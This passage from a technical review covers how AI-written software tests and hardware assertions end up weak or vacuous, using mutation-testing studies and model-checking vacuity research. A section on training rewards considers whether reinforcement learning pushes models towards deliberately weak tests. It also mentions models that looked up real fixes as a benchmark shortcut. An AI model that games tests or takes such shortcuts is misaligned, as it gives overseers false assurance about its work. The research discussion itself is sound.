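Tests from six of the seven models seemed about equally good on the rule-based mutants, where they scored between 72% and 75%, but their scores on the agent-written mutants ranged from 33% to 64%.

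The third set is hard by design. Sun and colleagues had a model write ten test suites for each bug and kept only mutants that got past more than three of them. This selects faults that models tend to miss, so the low scores partly reflect the selection. But the scores may also be too high, because the formula, unlike TestSuiteBench, does not exclude tests that fail on the correct program. Such tests kill mutants without checking anything useful. With the same agent software, only 30% of Sonnet 4.5's suites both failed on the original bug and passed on the correct fix.

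Better agent software mostly helped models produce tests that ran and reproduced the bug. When Sun and colleagues switched from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5's score on the third set rose from 64% to 72%, but the other six models each gained at most about three points.

### Tests for a program that has changed

In the studies described so far, the agents wrote their tests from a specification or a request. Often a model has only the code and has to decide whether it is right. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) examined what happens when that code differs slightly from a familiar program.

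The researchers took short Java and Python programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, and made 22,374 variants. Some edits changed the program's behaviour, for example by replacing + with −. Others, such as adding an empty `else` branch, giving a variable a misleading name or deleting the comments, left it the same. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote tests for each variant in a new session, without seeing the original program. The researchers asked for tests that covered the code well and passed on it.

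| Program that the model saw | Tests that pass on it | Branch coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 76% |
| Edited, same behaviour | 79% | 69% |
| Edited, different behaviour | 66% | 61% |

One of the programs reads a number n and then n strings, and counts the distinct strings. Haroon and colleagues changed it to read only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten distinct strings and an expected answer of 10, but the changed program returns 9.

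This was typical. Of 119,163 tests for programs with changed behaviour, 23,977 failed, and more than 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the models relied on patterns from their training data instead of working out what the code they were given does.

The failing tests can also be read more favourably, since the edits that change behaviour are ordinary mutants and nearly every failing test killed one. A careful programmer who saw a program ask for n strings and read n − 1 would probably suspect a mistake too. The models did not follow the instruction to write passing tests, but if the change had been an accident, GPT-5.2's test would have been the valuable one. The counts cannot show whether a model recalled the usual program or inferred what the programmer meant.

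The edits that preserve behaviour are better evidence that models react to superficial features, since no correct test should fail because of an empty `else`. However, part of the drop from 100% to 79% may have occurred because Haroon and colleagues kept only programs for which a model's first test suite passed completely. Some of those suites probably passed by luck, and a second suite for the same program could have contained failures even without an edit.

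### Expected values copied from the code

The opposite error is to believe the code when it is wrong. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, give an example in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote tests for a faulty addition function. Two of its five assertions were equivalent to these:

```python
def find_sum(a, b):
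    return a + b + 1    # the bug

assert find_sum(1, 2) == 4
assert find_sum(0, 0) == 1
```

The model worked out what the function returns and recorded that as the right answer, even though the function's name indicates that it should return a sum.

These assertions are wrong but not vacuous, because they would catch almost any change to the function, including the one that fixes it. Mutation testing would not expose the problem, because it treats the current program as correct. If a tool produced the mutant `return a + b`, the tests would kill it and their mutation score would rise, even though the mutant is the correct version.

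Copying explains some wrong tests, but it cannot explain the low scores in TestSuiteBench, where the agents had no code to copy from.

### Tools that discard failing tests

Some test generators add to the problem by keeping only tests that pass. Mathews and Nagappan studied two such tools in 2024, CoverAgent and CoverUp. CoverAgent runs each new test on the current code and keeps it only if it passes and raises coverage. It also tells the model to avoid writing tests similar to those that failed. CoverUp returns failures to the model for repair. A test that reveals a bug fails on the current code, so neither tool can keep it unchanged.

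They ran both tools, and Copilot, which does not filter its tests, on 287 faulty programs by students. They then ran the resulting tests on the faulty program and on a correct solution:

| Result | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on faulty, passes on correct (reveals the bug) | 194 | 470, all rejected | 400, all rejected |
| Fails on both | 66 | 1,296, all rejected | 235, all rejected |
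| Passes on both | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes on faulty, fails on correct (enforces the bug) | 12 | 171 | 62 |

About 60% of CoverAgent's final test suites and 68% of CoverUp's enforced the bug, compared with 4% of Copilot's. CoverAgent and CoverUp both used GPT-4o and generated tests that revealed bugs, but their filters removed those tests.

The same thing happened with a real bug. For more than three years, the mathematics library SymPy had the wrong Morse code for the digit 1. When Mathews and Nagappan ran CoverAgent and CoverUp on that version, both discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

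A filter that keeps only passing tests can also favour weak assertions. Suppose a model drafts 50 tests that check exact values, 10 of them with a wrong expected value, and 50 that check only that a result is not null. The filter removes only the 10 wrong tests, so the share of weak tests rises from 50% to 56%. Coverage does not correct this, because both kinds of test run the same code. Mathews and Nagappan did not measure this effect, and their figures describe the tools of 2024. The filter is a reasonable choice for a team that trusts its current code and wants to detect later changes.

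### Training that rewards passing

A third possible cause is how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward for writing tests depends only on whether they pass on working code, a test without assertions earns as much as a strict one and is less likely to fail, so training could push a model towards weak checks. A reward that also required tests to fail on broken code would remove the advantage of leaving out assertions.

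The mechanism is plausible, but these studies provide no evidence for it, since none of them trained a model with and without such a reward and compared the tests. The steady rise in *SWE Atlas* scores shows that current training does not inevitably produce weak tests, but it does not show which change in training helped.

None of the studies shows a model writing vacuous tests on purpose. They measure whether tests fail on broken code, and a vacuous test looks the same whether the model overlooked the problem or knew about it. GPT-5.4's mailbox test has an innocent explanation, since it is sensible to test that already-read messages are skipped. The models that looked up real fixes on *SWE Atlas* did take a shortcut, but they were looking for a correct solution.

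Showing that a model writes weak tests on purpose would take a different experiment. Researchers could tell the model in some runs that they will also run its tests on broken code, and see whether it writes stronger tests in those runs. If it does, it can write better tests than it usually does, though it might simply have read the warning as a request for more thorough work. Reasoning that shows the model knew a check was empty and submitted it anyway would be more direct evidence of intent.

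## Having the AI strengthen its own tests

A surviving mutant is a code change that the test suite fails to detect, so a tool can give it to a language model and request a test that passes on the original code but fails on the mutant. Repeating this raises mutation scores quickly and cheaply. There is less evidence that the new tests catch more real bugs, and if the original code is already wrong, the tests can expect the wrong behavior and fail when someone fixes it.

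### One round of the loop

The loop has six steps:

1. A language model writes tests for some code.
2. A tool runs the tests on the current code, which it treats as correct. It discards tests that fail or returns them to the model for repair.
3. A mutation tool runs the remaining tests on a set of mutants.
4. The model receives the surviving mutants, usually as the changed lines, and writes tests that should fail on them.
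5. The new tests go through steps 2 and 3.
6. The loop stops by a rule set in advance, such as no survivors left, two rounds without a new kill, or a maximum number of rounds.

Suppose a shop charges 5 for shipping, nothing on orders of 50 or more, and 10 extra for express delivery:

```python
def shipping(total, express):
    fee = 0 if total >= 50 else 5
    if express:
        fee += 10
    return fee
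```

A model drafts three tests:

```python
assert shipping(80, False) == 0
assert shipping(20, True) is not None
assert shipping(50, False) == 5
```

The third fails because the function returns 0 for an order of exactly 50, so the tool discards it. The other two leave three of five mutants alive. The model sees those three and adds two tests:

```python
assert shipping(50, False) == 0
assert shipping(20, True) == 15
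```

| Mutant | First two tests | All four tests |
|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `< 50` | killed | killed |
| the function returns null | killed | killed |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | survives | killed |
| the basic fee of 5 becomes 6 | survives | killed |
| `+= 10` becomes `-= 10` | survives | killed |
| Mutation score | 2/5 | 5/5 |

Both new tests pass on the current function and no mutant survives, so the loop stops after one round.

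### From MuTAP to Meta

MuTAP, which Dakhel and colleagues published in 2023, was the first system to combine test-writing language models with mutation testing, according to *Test vs Mutant* (2026). It gave a model the mutants that the model's tests had missed, and it was used mostly on small benchmark programs.

MutGen, the system that Wang and colleagues built, also shows the model any mutants that no test reaches. For the date-checking function described earlier, a plain request for tests gave a mutation score of 53%, which did not change in four rounds. MutGen reached 70% in one pass and 100% after two rounds. These are its results on 204 Java functions, all with Llama 3.3 70B:

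| | HumanEval-Java | LeetCode-Java |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 77.9% | 69.9% |
| MutGen, one pass | 89.5% | 89.1% |
| MutGen, four rounds | 93.3% | 94.7% |

Only part of the gain comes from the mutants. MutGen also replaces the comments in the code with a short summary and repairs failing tests. When Wang and colleagues switched off one part at a time, removing the summary lowered the final score most. Some mutants remained hard to kill. On HumanEval-Java, the tests caught only 18 of the 26 mutants that deleted a call to a method with no return value.

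Celik and Mahmoud (2026), in *GEM*, tried much less strengthening, with a single round and at most ten randomly chosen surviving mutants. Across four language models, mutation scores rose by about 4 to 9.5 percentage points on Python functions, by about one point on Java and not at all on C++. The Java and C++ scores were already between 86% and 90%, which left less room for improvement. The Python figures also exclude programs for which a model never produced a working test suite, which were about a fifth to a quarter of programs for the best model but more than three quarters for Llama 4 Maverick.

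Meta uses the loop to guard against particular kinds of bug. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that starts from a written description of a concern, such as an earlier privacy bug. A model writes a similar bug into a class. If the existing tests still pass, the model writes a test that must pass on the original class and fail on the altered one. Engineers review only the tests, so they spend no time on altered classes that behave the same as the original (equivalent mutants), though these still waste computing time.

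In late 2024, ACH processed 10,795 classes from apps such as WhatsApp and Messenger and produced 571 tests. Each caught a planted bug that no existing test caught, yet 277 added no line coverage, so a tool that selects tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed in two sessions, although they judged only 36% to be related to privacy. The acceptance rate was 90% at Messenger and 56% at WhatsApp, a difference that Foster and colleagues suggest may reflect different team cultures.

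### A pre-registered experiment

These results do not separate the effect of the loop from luck in the first draft. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, tried to separate the two in two pre-registered experiments. Otterson fixed the hypotheses, programs and analysis before paying for any runs, and the software would not start if the plan had changed.

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the first test suite for a Python module. A critic model then received the surviving mutants and wrote tests to kill them. The critic was either Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs about the same per token. It could add tests but not change or delete any, and each new test had to pass twice on the original code. The loop stopped after two rounds without a new kill, or after four rounds in total.

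In the first experiment, the loop with Sonnet 5 as critic killed every mutant that a single attempt killed and 105 more. But each condition had started from its own first suite, and first suites vary a lot. Five suites that Sonnet 5 later wrote for one module killed 29, 32, 35, 36 and 45 of the module's 69 mutants. Otterson noticed this problem only after a different AI model pointed it out in a review of the draft paper.

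The second experiment removed it. Otterson froze each first suite and ran every condition from the same copy, with five suites for each of four programs. Two of the programs, packaging and idna, are widely used Python packages, and the other two are Otterson's own. With Sonnet 5 as critic, the loop killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the frozen suites had missed:

| Program | Extra mutants killed per suite | Share of survivors killed |
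|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 5.0 | 50% |
| packaging | 24.8 | 77% |
| rag-guard | 4.4 | 87% |
| idna | 57.2 | 99% |

The 95% interval around the average runs from 59% to 94%, and the interval is itself rough because there were only four programs. In packaging, the loop raised the number of mutants caught by the average suite from about 35 to about 60, out of 69. The loop was compared with stopping after the first suite, so the 78% combines the effect of seeing the mutants with the effect of writing more tests. Having the critic write more tests without seeing the surviving mutants would have separated these effects.

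The loop was cheap. The 20 first suites cost $2.20, and the Sonnet 5 critic added $11.14, or 56 cents per suite and 2.4 cents per extra mutant killed. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 523 extra mutants, compared with 457 for Sonnet 5, and cost only $2.01, mainly because it wrote about a seventh as much text. In graph-guard, Sonnet 5 always left five of the ten surviving mutants alive, while GPT-5.6 Terra killed all ten in four of the five runs. Most of the mutants that one model failed to kill were therefore not equivalent.

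### Faults in the measuring instrument

Otterson's first analysis of the first experiment had found that GPT-5.6 Terra did far better as critic than Sonnet 5. Terra killed every mutant that Sonnet 5 killed, plus 217 more. The calculated probability of such a gap, if the two critics were equally good, was about 10⁻⁶⁵.

Nearly all of the gap came from a 16,000-token limit on each reply from Sonnet 5. Its replies were longer, and the limit cut some of them off. The software rejected the incomplete files for seemingly unrelated reasons and recorded zero kills. After Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected parts, the critics no longer differed on 32 of the 217 mutants. The other 185 belonged to a program that Otterson dropped because every rerun failed. The corrected comparison was five mutants to none, which is too few to establish a difference.

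Two earlier faults had similar effects. One was a crash that would have counted every mutant as a survivor, and the other kept the mutation tool from finding newly written tests. Either fault led to zero kills however good the tests were, so the measurement was itself vacuous. Otterson added a positive control, a test that must kill a mutant before a run can count. Invalid and repeated runs made up more than half of the $11.05 recorded for the first experiment.

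The software now labels cut-off replies but doesn't prevent them. In the second experiment, three of Sonnet 5's replies reached the new limit of 32,000 tokens. One of these cases accounts for 39 of GPT-5.6 Terra's 66 extra kills. Terra still had an advantage without that case, but Otterson treats the result as a comparison of two complete set-ups, including their limits and failures, rather than of the models' ability alone.

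### Faults the model never saw

The critic in Otterson's experiments was scored on the same mutants it had worked on. MutGen and GEM have the same weakness, and Celik and Mahmoud acknowledge that their gains may partly reflect success at the target they optimised for.

The shipping example shows how a perfect score can mislead. Suppose somebody changes the second line so that express orders no longer qualify for the free basic fee:

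```python
    fee = 0 if total >= 50 and not express else 5
```

An express order of 80 now costs 15 instead of 10. All four tests still pass because none of them includes a large express order, and no mutant in the loop required one to be caught.

A fairer evaluation would hide some of the mutants from the model and use only those for the final score. Holding back whole kinds of edit, using mutants from a different tool, or using real bugs would be better than hiding mutants at random, because the same test often catches two mutants of the same line.

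*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compared the mutation scores of tests with how many real bugs they caught. Eleven models, two of them in two modes, wrote tests for 318 Java methods whose bugs were known and fixed. When the models wrote tests from the fixed code, the models whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more of the original bugs (correlation 0.86). But the correlation was weak among different samples of tests from a single model.

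The second result matters more here because the loop raises the score of one model's tests. That result is not decisive, since Zhao and colleagues studied ordinary tests, not ones strengthened by a loop. Samples from one model also probably differ too little in quality to show a strong correlation.

Tests are harder to tune to the mutants if the mutants keep changing. In *Test vs Mutant*, one agent writes tests while another writes new mutants to get past them, and the resulting tests outperformed those of earlier language-model methods on real defects. This is the most direct evidence that this kind of training against mutants carries over to real bugs. The new mutants also need an independent check, because a change that gets past the tests may be harmless. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) prompts a model for mutants that the existing tests will miss, then runs a separate, much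 larger test suite on the survivors to find out which are real faults.

### When the current code is wrong

The loop discarded the assertion `shipping(50, False) == 5` because it failed on the existing function. But if the shop's policy is free shipping only on orders over 50, the assertion was right, and the `> 50` mutant that the loop killed is the correct program.

MutGen's repair step makes this more likely. If a test expects one value and the code returns another, MutGen prompts the model to replace the expected value with the code's result. It also has the model change a failing `assertTrue` to `assertFalse`. Wang and colleagues say they assume the original code is correct. They repaired about half of nearly 4,000 failing tests, though some of those had failed for other reasons, such as not compiling.

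Models can also copy a bug without such instructions, as Copilot did with the faulty addition function. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model asserted the wrong result when given the faulty version of a Java method, but the correct result when given the fixed version. They did not calculate mutation scores for tests written from faulty code, because mutation testing requires tests that pass, which excludes tests that expose the bug.

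This is not a defect if the aim is only to detect later changes, which is how Meta uses ACH. To find bugs that already exist, the loop needs a source of correct answers other than the code, such as a specification, a trusted older version or a person who knows the policy. Without one, it can at least log the tests it discards. In the first experiment, Otterson's software logged 19 tests that failed on the original code. Most such tests are probably mistakes, but a short list is easy to check, and Mathews and Nagappan found that tools had rejected hundreds of tests that revealed real bugs.

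### When a correct change makes tests fail

A test that checks more of a program's behaviour will also fail more often when that behaviour is changed on purpose. If the shop raises the limit for free shipping to 60, the new test for an order of 50 fails even though the program is correct.

*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this happens. The researchers generated tests for the code before a proposed change and ran them on the changed code. About 0.8% of tests from the mutation-guided system failed, compared with 0.9% from a system that aimed for coverage, so killing mutants did not make the tests noticeably more fragile. Some failures came from real bugs and others from intended changes. Each test was run against only one change, so a test that stays in a project for years may cause more trouble.

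Since September 2025, Meta has also had a system in production that writes tests meant to fail. A model reads a proposed change with its title and summary, infers what the engineer intended, and lists what could go wrong. For each risk, the model creates a mutant of the old version and writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant. If the test also fails on the proposed version, the change may contain a bug.

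Most of these failures were not confirmed as bugs, even after automatic filters had removed many false alarms. Becker and colleagues asked engineers about 41 of them, and the engineers confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, so reviewing these failures is worthwhile for high-risk changes if the engineers can tell whether a difference is intentional.

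A mutant can also lead the model to test something that nobody requires. For example, if a mutant changes the wording of an error message, the obvious way to kill it is to assert the exact wording. Running the tests on a second correct program, written separately to the same specification, would expose many such assertions. If the specification doesn't give the wording, the second program will probably word the message differently and fail the test.

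## Properties that hold trivially in hardware and model checking

Mistakes in a chip are very expensive to fix after manufacture, so hardware engineers often prove first that the design has certain properties. A proof covers every possible input, but it can succeed just because the situation that the property describes never arises. To detect this, engineers make the property stricter and run the proof again. If it still succeeds, part of the original property had no effect on the result.

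### A property that holds for lack of requests

Model checking is an automatic way to decide whether a system has a property. It treats the system as a set of states with transitions between them. A path is an endless sequence of states that follows the transitions. If the check fails, the model checker usually returns a counterexample, which is a path that violates the property.

Temporal properties describe how a system behaves over time. One language for writing them, computation tree logic, has these operators among others:

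| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG p | on every path, p holds now and at every later step |
| AF p | on every path, p holds now or at some later step |
| AX p | p holds in every possible next state |
| EF p | on at least one path, p holds now or at some later step |

"Every request is eventually granted" becomes

AG(req → AF grant)

A model checker can evaluate this formula in two stages. In the first, it marks every state with a grant, then repeatedly marks any state whose next states are all marked, until nothing changes. The marked states are those from which a grant must eventually come. In the second, it checks that every reachable state with a request is marked. If the system never makes a request, there are no such states to check, and the property holds even if the design has no working grant logic.

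A property of the form "if A then B" holds trivially when A, the antecedent, never happens. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, credit Beatty and Bryant (1994) with the name "antecedent failure" for this. Similarly, a test of every transaction in a ledger passes if the ledger is empty, and a theorem holds trivially if its hypotheses contradict each other.

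The request property is then vacuous for the set of designs that never make a request and differ from this one only in how they issue grants. The property accepts every design in that set, so its strength on the set is 0. It would still reject a design that made requests and ignored them.

Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa studied the problem in papers from 1997 and 2001. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumptions about the design's environment. For example, a bug might block requests, the property might name the wrong signal, or an assumption might rule out the inputs that lead to a request. Researchers still cite the 20% figure as the main reason to look for vacuity, although it reflects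 one company's experience with human-written specifications in the 1990s and is not a controlled count.

### Witness formulas

The simplest safeguard is to check separately that the antecedent can happen. For the request property, the formula to check is

EF req

which holds if at least one path leads to a request. Such a formula is a witness formula, because a path that satisfies it is a concrete example of the situation that the property describes. If EF req fails, the original property holds, but only by antecedent failure.

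Commercial tools now routinely check for vacuity. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) describes a set-up in which the verification tool JasperGold adds a "cover property" for each assertion's antecedent to check whether the antecedent can ever be true. If the tool proves an assertion but cannot reach its antecedent, the proof is vacuous.

### Replacing one part of the property

A witness formula tests only the antecedent. Beer and colleagues defined vacuity more generally. A system satisfies a property vacuously if at least one part of the property does not affect the result, meaning that the property still holds whatever formula replaces that part.

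There are infinitely many possible replacements, but Kupferman and Vardi showed that one is enough if the part occurs only once. Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, describe the test:

1. Count the negations that apply to the part. An even number makes its position positive, and an odd number makes it negative.
2. Replace the part with "false" in a positive position or "true" in a negative one.
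3. Check the new property on the same system. If it holds, the part did no work.

The replacement is the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy. Let φ[x] be the property with x in place of the part. If the part is in a positive position, making x true in more states can never turn φ[x] from true to false. This is because "and", "or", AG and AF all behave this way, and although a negation reverses the direction, an even number of negations cancels out. Since "false" is true in no state, φ[false] implies φ[x] for every x. If the system satisfies φ[false], it therefore satisfies the property with any replacement. If it doesn't, "false" is a replacement that changes the result. In a negative position the direction is reversed, so φ[true] implies φ[x] for every x.

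The request property has two parts to test, req and AF grant. An implication "A → B" means "not A, or B", so req is under one negation and AF grant is under none.

- Replacing AF grant with "false" gives AG(req → false), which is the same as AG ¬req, or "there is never a request".
- Replacing req with "true" gives AG(true → AF grant), which is the same as AG AF grant, or "there is always another grant to come".

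AG ¬req is the exact opposite of the witness formula EF req, so replacing AF grant finds the same fault as the witness check. Here are the results for four small systems:

| System | AG(req → AF grant) | AG ¬req | AG AF grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never requests and never grants | holds | holds | fails |
| May stay idle forever, and grants each request at the next step | holds | fails | fails |
| May request at any time, and grants every third step regardless | holds | fails | holds |
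| May request at any time, and never grants | fails | – | – |

Only the system that grants on request satisfies the property non-vacuously.

The single replacement does not work when a part occurs in both positive and negative positions. For example, AG(alarm → AX alarm) means that once an alarm is on, it stays on. Replacing both occurrences of "alarm" with "true" makes the property hold in every system, and so does replacing both with "false". The test would therefore report the property as vacuous everywhere, although a system whose alarm turns off violates it. One solution is to replace one occurrence at a time. Another is to replace both with a new signal x that can take any value at any step. AG(x → AX x) fails as soon as x is on and then off, so the alarm signal matters.

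Gurfinkel and Chechik point out another difficulty with repeated parts. If replacements can use only the system's existing signals, adding an unrelated signal can change the verdict from vacuous to non-vacuous. They and others therefore developed definitions under which adding such signals doesn't change the verdict. Some of these take a lot of computation to check, though Ball and Kupferman note that for linear temporal logic, another common language, detecting vacuity is no harder than model checking in computational complexity.

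### When a vacuous pass is harmless

The system that grants every third step fails the replacement test because AG AF grant holds, but the system is not faulty. Its designer may have chosen a fixed rotation because it is simple and fair. The test correctly shows that grants do not depend on requests, but the original requirement did not include that dependence.

Even a system that grants only on request can fail the test this way. If requests never stop coming and every request leads to a grant, grants never stop coming either, so AG AF grant holds.

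*Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) reports that engineers do not regard every detected vacuity as a problem. Users could therefore wait a long time for a vacuity check and get results that do not interest them. This finding conflicts with an earlier claim from IBM, in work that Ben-David also co-wrote, that vacuous passes always point to a problem.

Ben-David and colleagues propose a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over time. Suppose a property specifies what must happen if a cancellation comes exactly one step after a request. The system might produce both requests and cancellations, but never with that timing. Checking that each signal occurs would not reveal that the full condition never does. In their experience, this type of vacuity always indicated a problem in the design, its environment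 or the property, and detecting it added negligible running time.

Of the four systems above, the narrower notion would flag the one that never makes requests but not the one with a fixed rotation. This works well for everyday use, but it cannot detect when grants are independent of requests in a system where the designer intended requests to cause grants.

### Vacuity without a system

The tests so far need a design, but engineers often write properties before the design exists. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, therefore define vacuity for a property alone. One of their examples, in a notation where G and F apply to every path, is

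G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

This requires a grant to come eventually whether or not the system is busy, so the busy signal makes no difference and the whole formula is equivalent to G F grant. A property is inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts with a free signal, as in the alarm example, gives an equivalent property.

Fisman and colleagues considered a second definition, under which a property is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. They proved that the two definitions are equivalent, even though the second allows different parts of the property to be irrelevant in different systems. If each part of a property matters in at least one system that satisfies the property, those systems can be combined into one that can start in any of them. The combined system still satisfies the property, and every part matters in it, so it does not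 satisfy the property vacuously. The argument requires systems that can behave in more than one way, and the definitions differ for systems with only a single path.

An inherently vacuous property can still be a useful check. G F grant fails on any system that stops issuing grants, and so does the longer version with the busy signal. But the longer version appears to depend on the busy signal, so its writer probably meant something else.

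### Changing the property or changing the system

Ball and Kupferman point out that vacuity checks and coverage checks both repeat the verification after a change:

| Check | What changes | What stays the same | Meaning if verification still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | the property | the system | part of the property did no work |
| Coverage | the system | the property | the property does not depend on that part of the system |

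Coverage in this sense is mutation testing, not the share of code that runs. Researchers change the value of a variable in one state, or disable a branch, and see whether the property fails. They don't count visited states because a model checker may visit every reachable state whatever the property is, so the count would show nothing about the property.

A property can pass the vacuity check and still be weak. For example, a system that grants each request at the next step non-vacuously satisfies the property that every request is eventually granted. Only changing the system exposes this weakness. If a mutant delays every grant by a thousand steps, the property still holds, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

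### Vacuity in assertions written by language models

Hardware engineers describe a design in code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies how data moves between storage elements on each clock tick. They usually write properties as SystemVerilog assertions, and language models can now write these too. Two studies from 2026 measured how many model-written assertions are vacuous and got very different results.

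In *HierSVA*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the code of 342 modules from an open-source hardware library used in real chips. The models wrote assertions, which the researchers tried to prove with a commercial tool. On average, 2.7% of the assertions were vacuous because their antecedents could never be true, and ten of the twelve models had rates of 2.1% or less. The researchers also injected small faults into the modules and measured how many the assertions detected. The "formal core" is the part of the design that the proofs used.

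| Model | Proven non-vacuously | Vacuous | Faults detected | Formal core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 95.2% | 0.1% | 70.4% | 37.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.2% | 0.2% | 89.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 0.5% | 84.5% | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.5% | 1.8% | 70.5% | 34.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.0% | 6.5% | 58.4% | 33.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 58.2% | 15.4% | 37.8% | 26.5% |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.1% | 2.7% | 70.2% | 36.2% |

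The two models with the highest vacuity rates detected few faults, but a low rate did not guarantee a strong set of assertions. Qwen 3.6 Max had the fewest vacuous assertions and the most proofs, but it missed almost 30% of the faults. Nie and colleagues had excluded faults that assertions could not meaningfully detect, and their reference assertions caught all the rest. The figures leave out the third of the models' files that did not compile. Large modules built from many smaller ones were much harder. Formal-core coverage fell from 75.5% at the lowest level of the hierarchy to 5.9% at the second highest.

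Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, found far more vacuity. They examined two designs and two systems that use language models to turn written specifications into assertions:

| Design | System | Assertions | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| i2c | SANGAM | 245 | 72 (29%) |
| i2c | AssertionForge | 256 | 58 (23%) |
| GA_68 | SANGAM | 180 | 39 (22%) |
| GA_68 | AssertionForge | 224 | 75 (33%) |

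The paper prints 35.88% for the last row, but its counts give 33%. Mali and Karfa attribute the vacuity to signal names that do not exist in the design. If a model takes a signal name from the specification but the design uses a different one, the antecedent may never become true.

In one example, an assertion about a circuit that adds two numbers amounts to "if tmp is on, the lowest bit of the sum is the opposite of the correct value". The name tmp appears only in the specification. If the tool treats the missing signal as always off, the assertion passes even though the condition it places on the sum is wrong.

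The different inputs probably explain much of the gap between the studies. Nie and colleagues gave the models the design itself, which included the correct names, whereas the systems that Mali and Karfa examined did not strictly restrict the models to those names. Two designs are also too few to establish a general rate. Mali and Karfa recommend giving the model a list of valid signals and checking every name before the proof, which should remove this cause of vacuity with little effort.

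They also found that vacuous assertions inflated the coverage figures, with overall formal coverage ranging from 70% to 86%. A team that looked only at proofs and coverage could therefore miss the problem. Some researchers already report vacuity separately. For instance, *AssertMiner* (2025) lists the rate at which antecedents are true as one of its measures. *LASA* (2025) instead has a language model judge its own properties against nine vacuity rules. A tool that tries to reach the antecedent is more reliable because it can produce an actual path.

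### Wrong assertions

Wrong or over-strict assertions are a more common fault here than vacuous ones. Nie and colleagues also gave the models faulty modules with correct specifications, and told them to follow the specification. Of the 211 sets of assertions that could run on both the faulty and correct versions, 184 rejected the faulty module, but 122 also rejected the correct one. More than half of the sets therefore contained at least one wrong or over-strict assertion.

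A model that relies on faulty code can make the opposite mistake and treat the fault as correct behavior. Mali and Karfa put an error in the adder's carry logic and had a model write assertions from the code alone. Only 5 of the 14 assertions held for the correct adder. *SpecAlign* (2026) labeled 46 model-written assertions as contradicting the specification, although JasperGold had proved them. Such assertions can pass every vacuity check because their antecedents occur and their conclusions follow, even though those conclusions are not what the specification requires.

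### Proven assertions against injected bugs

In *AssertLLM2*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested assertions on larger designs. Their benchmark has 83 open-source designs averaging 2,888 lines, including processors, encryption cores and memory controllers. For each design, they made 20 versions with one bug each and used a formal comparison to remove any version equivalent to the original. Six models, mostly from 2025, wrote assertions from the specification without seeing the code. Wu and colleagues kept the assertions that JasperGold proved on the correct design and ran them on the faulty versions.

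| Model | Proven assertions per design | Connected logic | Logic used in proofs | Bugs caught, one run | Bugs caught, three runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 of 38 | 66% | 23% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 of 30 | 62% | 22% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 of 20 | 62% | 20% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 of 22 | 59% | 17% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 of 18 | 55% | 13% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
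| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 13 | 37% | 9% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

"Connected logic" is everything in the design that could influence a signal in an assertion. This measure is generous, because an assertion that at most one bit of a signal is on may be connected to a large part of the design even though its proof needs only the last few gates before that signal. For most models, the share of logic that the proofs used was only about a third of the connected share, and the share of bugs caught was smaller still.

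Wu and colleagues report no vacuity rate, and these scores do not mean that around 90% of the assertions were vacuous. A set of about 20 assertions can't cover every behaviour of a design with thousands of lines, however good each one is. Merging three runs raised every model's score, which suggests that missing assertions were a large part of the problem, as missing cases were in TestSuiteBench. The much higher fault detection in *HierSVA* can't be fairly compared with these scores, because its models were newer, saw the code and worked on modules from a library of basic components.

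### A loop that strengthens hardware assertions

The loop that returns surviving mutants to a language model also works for hardware. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis, 2026), GPT-5.4 first writes assertions, assumptions and helper code from the specification and the design. Each round uses 20 mutants of the design. If the assertions kill fewer than 85% of the mutants that are still meaningful hardware, the model strengthens the assertions for another round.

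Six of the seven designs finished between 90% and 100%:

| Design | Best round | Mutants killed |
|---|---|---|
| UP8 (small processor) | 1 | 100% |
| SHA3 (hashing) | 1 | 100% |
| FFT (signal processing) | 2 | 93.8% |
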